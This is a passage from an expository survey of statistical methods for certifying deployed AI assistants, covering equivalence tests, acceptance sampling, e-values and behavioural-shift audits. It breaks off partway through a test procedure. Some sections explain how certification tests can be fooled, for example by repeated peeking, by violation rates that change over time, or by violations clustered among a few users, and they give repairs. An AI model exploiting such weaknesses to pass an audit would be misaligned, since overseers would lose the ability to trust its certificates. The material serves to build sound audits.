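So far the auditor has known the reference or the limits in advance. But an auditor might have only samples from two versions of an assistant, and want to know whether an update changed its behaviour by more than a permitted amount. Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, study a general form of this problem. The *trade-off function* $T(P,Q)$ of two distributions gives, for each false-alarm probability $\alpha$, the smallest possible chance of a miss in a test of $P$ against $Q$. The higher the function, the harder the two are to tell apart. The hypotheses are

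$$H_0: T(P,Q)(\alpha) \ge f_0(\alpha) \text{ for every } \alpha, \qquad H_1: T(P,Q)(\alpha) < f_1(\alpha) \text{ for some } \alpha,$$

where $f_1$ is a lower curve than $f_0$, and the gap between the curves is the indifference zone. Tolerant testing is the special case in which $f_0(\alpha) = \max\{1-\varepsilon_1-\alpha,\, 0\}$, and $f_1$ is the same with $\varepsilon_2$.

For arbitrary distributions on the real line, Shi and colleagues prove that the error sum is at least 1 at every sample size, provided $f_1(0) > 0$. $P$ and $Q$ may differ only in a pattern too intricate for any finite sample to reveal. A test becomes possible if the events that best separate $P$ from $Q$ belong to a family of limited complexity, specifically one with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the family can pick out every subset.

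For each event in this family, their test estimates from the two samples how well the event separates $P$ from $Q$. It rejects $H_0$ if, after allowing for sampling error, some event separates them better than $f_0$ permits. The bound on false alarms holds whether or not the assumption about the family is true, but the guaranteed power depends on it. An auditor can therefore trust a rejection even if the family was unsuitable, but a pass shows that the versions are similar only if the family was suitable.

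A moderate sample can be enough when the structure is simple. Suppose each output has a single numerical score, and a higher score is always stronger evidence for the same version. By their formula, about 3,500 outputs from each version are then enough to distinguish distances up to $\varepsilon_1$ from distances above $\varepsilon_1 + 0.1$, with both error probabilities at most 5%.

With $k$ categories, the auditor can search every possible set of categories, so the assumption holds automatically and the VC dimension is $k$. Up to logarithmic factors, the smallest detectable gap with $n$ outputs from each version is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which matches the known rate for tolerant testing. For an equality test against a known reference, the smallest detectable gap is of order $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. The general test does not achieve this smaller gap when $\varepsilon_1 = 0$, because it is designed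 to work for any pair of curves. For the assistant's three categories, the search covers only eight events, and a pass requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

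## 1982 to 2016: Certifying rare failures and several limits at once

Testers must decide which claim needs proof before they collect a sample. Drug regulators had to make this decision for generic drugs in the 1980s, and engineers had to make it for software whose failure could kill people. The statistical methods they developed apply directly to an AI assistant that has to meet several limits, including one on a rare kind of failure.

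### Proving that two drugs are equivalent

A generic drug should deliver about as much of its active ingredient to the blood as the original does. The usual analysis tested the null hypothesis that both drugs deliver exactly the same amount on average. The manufacturer could claim equivalence if the data showed no significant difference and the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect an important one.

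Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that the old method can reject equivalence because a study is more precise. Suppose two drugs count as equivalent if their averages differ by less than 20 units, and a small study finds a difference of 10. The old method declares the drugs equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, although the more precise study is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. The method could also approve drugs that weren't equivalent up to 9.6% of the time in a study with about 40 subjects, and the maximum approaches 20% in larger studies.

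Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), favoured making "not equivalent" the null hypothesis. With $\mu_T$ and $\mu_R$ for the averages of the test drug and the reference drug, and $\theta_1 < \theta_2$ for the limits on their difference,

$$H_0:\ \mu_T-\mu_R \le \theta_1 \ \text{ or } \ \mu_T-\mu_R \ge \theta_2, \qquad H_1:\ \theta_1 < \mu_T-\mu_R < \theta_2.$$

The *two one-sided tests* procedure checks each limit separately at level $\alpha$ and declares equivalence only if the drug passes both checks. For normally distributed data, this is the same as requiring a confidence interval with coverage $1-2\alpha$ to lie between the limits. The FDA, for example, requires a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages to fall within 80% to 125%. Berger and Hsu (1996) warn in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence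 sets* that the match between level $\alpha$ and coverage $1-2\alpha$ does not hold in general.

The same method applies to the refusal limits of 2% and 10%. With 400 conversations and a level of 5%, the lower test requires at least 14 refusals and the upper test allows at most 29. This is the same rule that the least-favourable weights gave earlier, apart from the drawing of lots, and the auditor can find it without the weights. With 100 conversations, the lower test requires at least six refusals and the upper test allows at most four, so no sample can pass both tests and certification is impossible.

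Some statisticians disliked this severity towards small studies. Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful procedure, whose p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. Schuirmann objected that a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which is very weak evidence on both limits, would then count as significant with a p-value of 0.04. Schuirmann thought an inadequate study should have no chance of establishing equivalence.

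### One test for every limit

Schuirmann's procedure is a special case of the *intersection–union test*, which handles any number of limits. Berger (1980) had already described the general test in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, which a journal published in 1982. Berger had not found the test in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. The paper's example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. The test checks each standard at level $\alpha$ and accepts the fabric only if it passes every check.

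People who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false finding. Here they don't, for the same reason that the auditor could add a refusal check earlier without raising the chance of a false certificate. If the product breaches limit $i$, then

$$P(\text{passes every test}) \ \le\ P(\text{passes test } i) \ \le\ \alpha.$$

The argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, and the number of limits doesn't appear in it.

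An alarm test combines its checks in the opposite way, raising the alarm if any one of them fails. With ten independent checks at level 5%, an acceptable assistant could set off a false alarm up to about 40% of the time. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) distinguishes tests combined in this way, which need individual levels below $\alpha$, from intersection–union tests, whose component tests can each use $\alpha$.

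The unacceptable product that is hardest to catch barely fails one standard and is excellent on all the others. Berger proves that when the limits are one-sided, the chance of accepting such a product comes arbitrarily close to $\alpha$, so the test is not needlessly strict about false certificates. Under further conditions, a theorem from Lehmann's 1952 paper shows that it is also the most powerful of the tests that don't randomize and never turn a pass into a fail when a measurement improves. Hauck and Anderson get their extra power by using a test outside that class.

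Each added limit gives an acceptable product another chance to fail. If an acceptable product fails test $i$ with probability $\beta_i$, then

$$1 - \sum_i \beta_i \ \le\ P(\text{certificate}) \ \le\ 1 - \max_i \beta_i.$$

The lower bound needs no independence either, which is useful because violations and refusals come from the same conversations.

### How many violations to allow

For violations, the least-favourable rates are the edges of the indifference zone, 0.1% and 0.3%, so the auditor has to check only those two.

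The simplest plan allows no violations. An assistant with a 0.3% violation rate gets through $n$ conversations without one with probability $0.997^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 998$. But an acceptable assistant with a 0.1% rate passes this test only 36.8% of the time. Allowing a few violations requires a larger sample but is fairer to the provider, because acceptable assistants pass more often. The table gives the smallest sample that keeps the probability of a false certificate at or below 5%.

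| Violations allowed | Conversations | Certified at a rate of 0.1% | Certified at a rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998 | 37% | 61% |
| 1 | 1,580 | 53% | 81% |
| 2 | 2,097 | 65% | 91% |
| 4 | 3,049 | 81% | 98% |
| 6 | 3,945 | 89% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 4,809 | 94% | 99.9% |

Plans of this type come from *acceptance sampling*, in which a buyer inspects part of a batch and accepts or rejects the whole. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The chance of a false certificate is called the *consumer's risk*, and the chance of wrongly withholding one is the *producer's risk*. The zero-violation plan protects the consumer with few tests but puts nearly all the remaining risk on the producer. A provider whose assistant's violation rate is well below the limit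 may still prefer it.

Adding the refusal limits barely reduces the power at these sample sizes. With 3,049 conversations, the auditor certifies if there are at most four violations and between 75 and 277 refusals. An assistant with a refusal rate between 4% and 6% practically never fails the refusal check, so the joint power stays at 81%. The chance of a false certificate is still at most 5%. With 998 conversations, the refusal count has to be between 28 and 83, and an assistant with a 4% refusal rate falls outside that range about 1.8% of the time. The joint power is then at least 36.8% − 1.8% = 35%.

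The loss is much larger when several limits are as tight as the one on violations. Suppose the policy distinguishes ten kinds of violation, each with limits of 0.1% and 0.3%, and the assistant commits each kind in 0.1% of conversations. Under the four-violation plan, it would pass all ten tests about 12% of the time. Under a plan that allows 12 violations of each kind in 6,478 conversations, it would pass each test 98.4% of the time, and so pass all ten at least 84% of the time. Ten limits therefore need about twice as many conversations as one, if the auditor can score each conversation for all ten kinds.

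### Failures too rare to test for

With no failures allowed, the required sample size is about 3 divided by the limit on the failure rate, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. To show that a disastrous output occurs less than once in a million conversations, the auditor needs about three million conversations without one. Similarly, ruling out an average of one failure a year requires about three years of observed use, or the equivalent in testing, with no failures.

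In 1993, two papers applied this kind of reasoning to software for aircraft and other critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and engineers testing 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. The paper's worked example makes "ultrareliable" the null hypothesis, so β is the probability of accepting a system that is not ultrareliable. A certifying test reverses the hypotheses and bounds this probability by its level, but the required testing time would still be impractical.

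Such requirements are not absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at a billionth of a failure per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. They look for other evidence that might fill the gap, and find that none of it goes far enough:

- Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, since the frequent faults show up first. In one control system, the total testing time rose from 22 to 70 times the estimated mean time to failure as debugging went on. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long clean run would rule that out.
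- A development method that has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ gives, for an observer with no prior opinion, a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that it will succeed again. Eight successes give 90%, and only if the new project really resembles the old ones.
- A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the surrounding system so that it does not depend on extreme reliability from the software. They cite a British guideline for nuclear plants under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

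Language models are easier to test in bulk than flight computers, because many copies can run at once on stored prompts. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing falls to 1.3 years. They add that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. Scoring is therefore likely to be the practical limit on testing an assistant.

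### What 271 million driverless miles establish

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This is the zero-failure plan with miles in place of conversations. Even a fleet with a third of the human death rate would pass only 37% of the time, the same pass rate as the assistant's.

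Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing an improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Their formula uses the random variation at the fleet's lower rate, which makes the test's true level about 7% instead of 5%. Keeping the level at 5% raises the mileage for an 80% chance to about 13 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

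Waymo has since covered almost exactly the shorter distance, much of it with paying passengers. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company reported 841 fewer injury crashes in 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. These figures imply about 185 crashes against an expected 1,026, a difference too large to be due to chance.

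The choice of benchmark matters far more. Waymo's benchmark works out at 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Kalra and Paddock's national figure is 0.77 reported injuries per million. City driving should have a higher benchmark than driving on all roads, and the first figure is for crashes while the second is for injured people. Even so, Waymo's own rate of about 0.68 is only 12% below the national figure, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, also cautions that the result depends on the method.

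An independent comparison supports the direction of the claim. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles. However, the average over cities can be low even when one city's crash rate is high, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin in its title. A regulator who wanted assurance about every city would need an intersection–union test with a separate limit for each.

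Waymo's 271 million miles fall slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's standard for deaths even if none occurred, because a fleet with the human death rate would have a 5.2% chance of driving that far without one. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's large reduction in injury crashes makes a lower death rate plausible, but estimating the death rate from it requires an assumption about how often Waymo's crashes kill. Waymo also changed its software over the years it drove these miles, so the record reflects a series of systems more than the one now on the road.

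### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate (the *prior*) and updates it with the data. Under a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another $t$. More reassuring conclusions require a more confident prior. An engineer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure from the start.

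Few people could defend a complete prior distribution. Littlewood and others later developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least reassuring result.

Suppose the auditor can defend one belief about the assistant, based on audits of similar ones: with probability at least $\theta$, its violation rate is 0.1% or less. Let $A$ be the chance that an assistant at 0.1% obtains a certificate, and $B$ the chance that one at 0.3% does. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly 0.1% and the rest on exactly 0.3%, so that

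$$P(\text{rate} \ge 0.3\% \mid \text{certificate}) \ \le\ \frac{(1-\theta)B}{(1-\theta)B + \theta A}.$$

These two rates are the least-favourable pair for the minimax test. Both methods look for the same hardest case, but the Bayesian one also needs the weight $\theta$.

| Prior belief θ that the rate is 0.1% or less | Worst case after 998 conversations, none allowed | Worst case after 3,049 conversations, four allowed |
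|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 36% |
| 50% | 12% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The table bounds the probability that a certified assistant is unacceptable, which a minimax test cannot do. But a provider and a sceptical regulator would start with different values of the initial belief $\theta$, and the test data cannot show which is right. To get the worst-case probability below 5%, a reader needs an initial belief of at least 72% with the shorter plan and 54% with the longer one. An auditor can avoid choosing a value by publishing $A$ and $B$, so that readers can insert their own $\theta$.

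The bound uses only the fact that the auditor issued a certificate. If the auditor conditions on the exact count, a single violation makes the bound useless. The stated belief allows a prior that puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of zero and the rest on 0.3%. One violation rules out zero, which leaves all the probability on 0.3%. To get a useful bound, the auditor has to defend a further belief, such as a floor on the rate of a typical acceptable assistant.

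Conservative Bayesian inference gains most over a minimax test when the assessor has good reason to think that a failure is impossible. Suppose that probability is at least 90%, and the system has run for $t$ hours without failing. If $x$ is the chance that a faulty system would survive $t$ hours, the probability of a failure in the next $t$ hours is at most

$$\max_{0\le x\le 1}\ \frac{0.1\,x(1-x)}{0.9+0.1\,x} \ \approx\ 2.6\%,$$

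compared with 50% under the ignorance prior. With an initial belief of 50%, the bound is 17%. A proof about a small program might justify such a belief. Nobody can hold it about a car's chance of ever being in a fatal crash, or about violations by an assistant that already commits one in every thousand conversations.

The calculations for both methods assume that the failure rate is the same in testing and in use, and that each conversation or mile is independent of the others. A prior belief does not correct for a sampling scheme that violates these assumptions.

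## 2019 to 2025: Tests that may stop at any time

All the plans so far fix the number of conversations in advance and allow the auditor one look at the result. In practice, scores arrive one at a time, and an auditor may be tempted to act on them. Suppose an auditor scores 998 conversations under the plan that allows no violations, and finds one. The auditor could continue to 1,580 conversations, where the next plan allows one violation, then to 2,097, where another allows two, and so on through all six plans. Each plan alone certifies an assistant with a 0.3% violation rate at most 5% of the time. An auditor who tries all six in turn, stopping at the first success, certifies that assistant 14% of the time. With an endless series of larger plans, the probability would approach 100%. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, link the recent reproducibility crisis in science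 largely to this kind of peeking.

### Wald's two thresholds

In 1945 Wald published a test with no fixed sample size. The statistician updates a likelihood ratio after each observation, and stops once it is high enough or low enough. For the violation limit, count every conversation without a violation as clean and let

$$M_n = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.997}\right)^{n_{\text{clean}}} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{n_{\text{viol}}}.$$

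$M_n$ is the probability of the first $n$ scores at a violation rate of 0.1%, divided by their probability at 0.3%. The auditor certifies when $M_n$ reaches an upper threshold $A$, refuses a certificate when it falls to a lower threshold $B$, and otherwise scores another conversation. Wald's approximations are $A = (1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $B = \beta/(1-\alpha)$, which give 19 and 1/19 when both error probabilities are set to 5%. The slightly wider thresholds of 20 and 1/20 guarantee that neither error probability exceeds 5%. The auditor then needs about 3,100 conversations on average if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 2,400 if it is 0.3%. A fixed-size test with the same error bounds needs about 5,000.

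In the late 1960s Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins dropped the lower threshold. Their test stops only when it rejects the null hypothesis, so a certifying test of this kind stops only when it issues a certificate. If the assistant is bad, the test will usually never stop on its own, and the auditor ends it when the money runs out.

### E-values and Ville's inequality

An *e-value* is a statistic $E \ge 0$ whose mean is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2025) reports that researchers used such statistics in several papers between 2018 and 2020, under different names or none, and agreed on the present name in 2020.

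Statisticians usually think of an e-value as the payout of a bet against the null. A gambler stakes one unit of money and receives $E$ units back. If the null is true, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the mean payout is at most 1 and the chance of a payout of 20 or more is at most 1/20. A large payout is therefore evidence that the null is false.

A gambler who stakes everything again on each new observation has capital $M_n = E_1 E_2 \cdots E_n$. If each $E_i$ has a mean of at most 1 given all the earlier observations, the product does too, and probabilists call it a *test supermartingale*. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, covers the whole history of the product at once:

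$$P\big(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{ for some } n\big) \ \le\ \alpha \quad \text{for every } P \text{ in the null}.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler leaves the game as soon as the capital reaches 20. Leaving early cannot turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the average capital is still at most 1. But if the gambler reaches 20 with probability $\pi$, the average is at least $20\pi$, so $\pi$ is at most 5%. An auditor who certifies when the product reaches 20 can therefore check it after every conversation, stop for any reason and resume a year later.

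This also helps when a provider keeps applying. With twenty separate fixed-size audits, an assistant at 0.3% had about a 53% chance of getting at least one certificate. If the auditor carries the product over from one application to the next, that chance is at most 5%, however many times the provider applies. This requires that the assistant stay the same and that the auditor keep a record of it.

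### The best e-value for a composite null

The constant 1 is an e-value, so validity alone does not make an e-value useful. We can compare e-values by the mean of $\ln E$ under an alternative distribution $Q$. The logarithm of the gambler's capital is a sum of these $\ln E$ terms, so this mean is the rate at which the log capital grows. When the null contains a single distribution $P$, the best e-value is the likelihood ratio $q/p$, and its growth rate is the KL divergence $D(Q\|P)$. When the null is composite, the right choice of denominator is less obvious.

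Larsson and colleagues prove that there is always an answer. For any null and any single alternative $Q$, with no conditions on either, there is an e-value $E^*$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\frac{E}{E^*}\right] \le 1 \quad \text{for every other e-value } E.$$

It follows that no other e-value has a higher mean logarithm under $Q$. They call $E^*$ the *numeraire*, after the benchmark portfolio in mathematical finance. It is a likelihood ratio, $E^* = q/p^*$, and $P^*$ is the *reverse information projection* of $Q$ onto the null. For categorical data, $P^*$ is the closest distribution to $Q$ in KL divergence among all mixtures of the null's members and the limits of such mixtures. The best growth rate equals that smallest divergence.

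Sometimes the probabilities in $P^*$ add up to less than 1. Suppose the null is still a violation rate of 0.3% or more, and the auditor bets that the assistant never commits violations. The best e-value is 1/0.997 for a clean conversation and 0 for a violation. Dividing $q$ by $E^*$ gives a $P^*$ with 0.997 on clean conversations and 0 on violations, for a total of 0.997. The missing 0.003 would go to violations, which cannot happen under $Q$, so leaving it out does not change the divergence. The running product of e-values reaches 20 after 998 clean conversations and falls to 0 at the first violation, so this test is the same as the zero-violation plan.

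*Universal inference*, an older method from 2020, is simpler to compute. It divides $q$ by the largest probability that any distribution in the null gives to the data. For every $p$ in the null, the result is at most $q/p$, so its mean under $p$ is at most 1. Larsson and colleagues show that the result is also never larger than the numeraire, and for a composite null it usually has a positive probability of being smaller.

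### The projection and the least-favourable distribution

Both $P^*$ and the classical least-favourable distribution stand in for a whole null hypothesis, and for one-sided limits they are often the same. For violations, both put all their weight on the boundary rate of 0.3%. They differ for the refusal certificate based on 400 conversations. Against an alternative of 5%, the least-favourable distribution puts 66% of its weight on a rate of 2% and 34% on a rate of 10%, while $P^*$, the reverse information projection, puts 53% and 47% on those rates.

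| Method | Certifies at | Power at 5% refusals | False certificates at 2% | False certificates at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-favourable weights, no drawing of lots | 14 to 29 refusals | 92% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Optimal e-value of 20 or more | 16 to 25 refusals | 74% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Universal inference of 20 or more | 17 to 24 refusals | 63% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The least-favourable weights maximise power for one level and one sample size, while the projection maximises the average logarithm of the evidence and does not depend on the level. For a single batch of 400, the projection is clearly worse, because the threshold of 20 gives a false-alarm rate below 1% when 5% is permitted.

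In exchange, the auditor can continue testing after an inconclusive result. Fifteen refusals in 400 conversations give an e-value of 11, which is too low for a certificate, but a second batch with an e-value of 1.8 or more would be enough for one. An auditor whose classical test has just failed at 13 refusals cannot validly add a second batch.

The auditor cannot bet on refusals against both limits together one conversation at a time, because a single conversation provides no evidence for this certificate and the best e-value is therefore 1. The auditor can instead run a separate product against each limit. Against the 2% limit, a refusal multiplies the product by 2.5 and any other conversation multiplies it by 0.969. Against the 10% limit, the factors are 0.5 and 1.056. The auditor certifies only after both products have reached 20. This is a sequential form of the intersection–union test,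 so the chance of a false certificate is still at most 5%. At a true refusal rate of 5%, each product takes roughly 200 conversations to reach 20.

### Composite alternatives and contaminated data

The numeraire needs a single alternative, while an acceptable set has many members. A natural goal is then to maximise the worst-case growth rate over the alternative. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal e-variables under constraints*, report that their 2025 work solved this problem whenever a least-favourable pair $(Q_0, Q_1)$ in Huber's sense exists. The ratio $q_1/q_0$ is then the optimal e-value, and its guaranteed growth rate is $D(Q_1\|Q_0)$, the smallest divergence between any member of the alternative and any member of the null.

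This works because of stochastic dominance. Among the distributions in the null, the ratio has its largest mean under $Q_0$, where the mean is 1. Among those in the alternative, the logarithm of the ratio has its smallest mean under $Q_1$. Huber's clipped ratios are therefore already e-values, so the auditor can multiply them and stop at any time.

If up to one entry in 2,000 in a log may be arbitrary, then in the worst case an assistant that commits violations 0.3% of the time appears to do so 0.29985% of the time, and one that commits them 0.1% of the time appears to do so 0.14995% of the time. With these two apparent rates, each violation multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1/2 instead of 1/3. In the worst case, the 0.1% assistant needs an average of about 6,500 conversations to earn a certificate, roughly double the number needed with a clean log.

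For nulls without such a pair, Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, start from the reverse information projection. They clip $q/p^*$ to a range from $c'$ to $c''$, call the result $r$, and use

$$E(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\sup_{P}\mathbb{E}_P[r] + (c''-c')\,\varepsilon},$$

where $P$ ranges over the uncontaminated null. Moving a probability of $\varepsilon$ from the lowest value of $r$ to the highest raises its mean by at most $(c''-c')\varepsilon$, so the denominator covers the worst that contamination can do. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses how to corrupt each observation after seeing all the earlier ones. In simulations where 1% of the data came from a heavy-tailed distribution and the null was otherwise true, the ordinary products swung erratically and the robust ones did not grow. The method gives up some growth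 for this, though the loss vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0.

*Optimal e-variables under constraints* also covers data that a provider releases only in a disguised form. Suppose the provider flips each violation score with a fixed probability, so that nobody can be sure whether a particular conversation contained a violation. For yes-or-no data, Saha and Ramdas prove that such flipping is the best scheme at any given strength of privacy, and the best e-value is the likelihood ratio of the flipped scores. Flipping makes rare violations much harder to measure. If one score in 21 is flipped, every thousand conversations will include about 47 false violations, while the auditor is trying to distinguish a true rate of one per thousand from three per thousand. At a true rate of 0.1%, the auditor would need about 86,000 conversations on average to reach a certificate.

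### A certificate for violations

With undisguised scores and a clean log, the auditor can use Wald's ratio as it stands. Each clean conversation multiplies the product by 0.999/0.997, or about 1.002, and each violation divides it by 3. At a violation rate of $r$, the mean of this factor is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{0.999}{0.997} + \frac{r}{3}.$$

At $r = 0.003$ the factor's mean is 1. The mean falls as $r$ rises, because the factor is smaller for a violation than for a clean conversation, so the factor is an e-value for every rate of 0.3% or more. A single product of these factors is therefore valid for all these rates.

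A certificate at the 5% level requires $M_n \ge 20$. Taking logarithms, each clean conversation adds 0.002004, each violation subtracts $\ln 3 = 1.0986$, and the target is $\ln 20 = 2.9957$. This works out as

$$n_{\text{clean}} \ \ge\ 1{,}494.9 + 548.2\, n_{\text{viol}}.$$

An assistant with no violations is certified after 1,495 conversations, and each violation adds about 548 clean conversations to the number required. An assistant with four violations is certified after 3,692 conversations, compared with 3,049 under the fixed-size plan that allows four.

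At a true rate of 0.1%, the logarithm grows by an average of $0.999 \times 0.002004 - 0.001 \times 1.0986 = 0.000903$ per conversation. Dividing 2.9957 by this shows that the product takes about 3,300 conversations on average to reach 20. The quotient is accurate to within three conversations because the product rises in such small steps that it barely overshoots 20. For the same reason, the bound from Ville's inequality is nearly exact here. If the auditor sets no limit on the number of conversations, an assistant at exactly 0.3% is certified between 4.99% and 5% of the time.

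The test ends sooner for better assistants. It takes about 2,060 conversations on average at a true rate of 0.05%, and about 8,500 at 0.15%. Above 0.182%, the product shrinks on average and the assistant may never receive the certificate.

### What stopping freely costs

Some audits take much longer than the average. Just over half of assistants with a 0.1% violation rate are certified by 2,594 conversations, but 6% remain uncertified after 7,000. The table compares the fixed-size plans with the product when the auditor checks it after every conversation.

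| Conversations | Certified by a fixed-size plan | Certified by the product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 998 | 37% | 0% |
| 1,580 | 53% | 22% |
| 2,097 | 65% | 42% |
| 3,049 | 81% | 56% |
| 3,945 | 89% | 75% |
| 4,809 | 94% | 85% |

An auditor who knows in advance that the budget is 4,809 conversations and doesn't need an early answer should use the fixed-size plan. Part of the gap comes from error probability that is set aside in the product for later looks. By 4,809 conversations, the product has certified an assistant at 0.3% only 4.2% of the time, and an auditor who stops there leaves the remaining error probability unused. The product is the better choice when conversations are expensive to score, when most assistants are expected to be good, or when the budget might change.

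Unlimited time also makes it possible to test without an indifference zone. With a fixed sample, no test has useful guaranteed power if the two sets touch. The adaptive alarm test of Saha and Ramdas takes as its alternative everything outside a total variation neighbourhood. They prove that it eventually raises the alarm for every distribution outside the neighbourhood in which all the categories can occur. Near the boundary, the average waiting time is of the order of $\ln\ln(1/\Gamma)/\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the best possible growth rate for the true distribution, and it goes to infinity as the distribution approaches the neighbourhood.

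Certificates have a similar limit. To be sure of eventually certifying every assistant below 0.3%, an auditor can average several products, each betting on a different rate, since an average of e-values is an e-value. But any valid test that is sure to certify an assistant at 0.29% needs at least about 1.8 million conversations on average, so an auditor with a realistic budget still needs an indifference zone.

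### The assumption that remains

Ville's inequality does not require independent observations, but each factor must have a mean of at most 1 given the past. Like the fixed-size certificate, the violation certificate therefore requires that an unacceptable assistant's chance of a violation, given the earlier conversations, never fall below 0.3%.

The order of the conversations can break this condition. Suppose an assistant's violation rate is 0.1% in its first 2,500 conversations and 0.5% in the next 2,500, and the auditor scores them as they happen. The average rate is 0.3%, but the assistant receives a certificate by the halfway point 42% of the time. Drawing conversations at random from the complete log would remove this problem, but the auditor would have to wait for the log.

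Clustered violations make the test less reliable still, and stopping early makes the problem worse. The fixed-size plan had a 47% chance of certifying the assistant that commits violations in every conversation with 0.3% of users and in none with the others. The product reaches 20 after 1,495 clean conversations, which at 20 conversations per user come from only 75 users. There is an 80% chance that none of those users is affected.

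The auditor can repair the test by treating each user as one observation. Let $Z$ be the share of a user's scored conversations that contain violations. The factor $1 + 0.669\,(0.003 - Z)$ equals 1.002 for a user with no violations and 1/3 for a user whose scored conversations all contain violations, as before. Its mean is at most 1 whenever the expected share, given the earlier users, is at least 0.3%, however violations cluster within a user. Larsson and colleagues use the same linear form for any bounded score with a limit on its mean. The test now requires 1,495 clean users instead of 1,495 clean conversations, so at 20 conversations each the shortest possible audit takes 29,900 conversations.

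## 2023 to 2026: Statistical audits of deployed models

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), by Ben Chugg, Santiago Cortes-Gomez, Bryan Wilder and Aaditya Ramdas, applies these sequential tests to deployed models. It uses e-values to test the null hypothesis that a model's average output is the same for two groups of people against the alternative that the averages differ.

To compare refusal rates between two groups, the auditor pairs each user from one group with a user from the other. $A$ is 1 if the model refuses the first user and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is the same for the second. Each pair multiplies a running product by $1+\lambda(A-B)$, where the stake $\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on earlier pairs. If the refusal rates are equal, this factor has a mean of 1 for any stake, so an auditor who rejects equality when the product reaches 20 tests at the 5% level. With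 the best stake, the product takes about 800 pairs on average to reach 20 if the refusal rates are 8% and 5%, and about 2,900 if they are 6.5% and 5%.

The method also works on records collected for another purpose, if the auditor knows each record's chance of selection. The null is composite, since only the averages have to agree. But the null has no tolerance, so the test will eventually reject if there is any difference, however small. Until it rejects, the auditor has no bound on how large the difference might be.

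### A tolerance around a certified version

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, added a tolerance. They imagine a regulator who has certified a model and later wants to check, using only its public interface, that the deployed version still behaves like the certified one. A scoring function gives every answer a number from 0 to 1, such as a toxicity score. Let $P$ be the distribution of scores for the certified version and $P'$ the distribution for the current one. The null hypothesis is $D(P,P') \le \epsilon$ and the alternative is $D(P,P') > \epsilon$, where

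$$D(P,P') = \sup_{\phi \in \Phi} \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(b) - \phi(b')\big].$$

Here $b$ is a score from the certified version, $b'$ is a score from the current one, and $\Phi$ is a family of small neural networks whose outputs lie between $-q$ and $q$ for some $q < 1/2$. The test runs as follows:

1. Send the next prompt to both versions and score the two answers.
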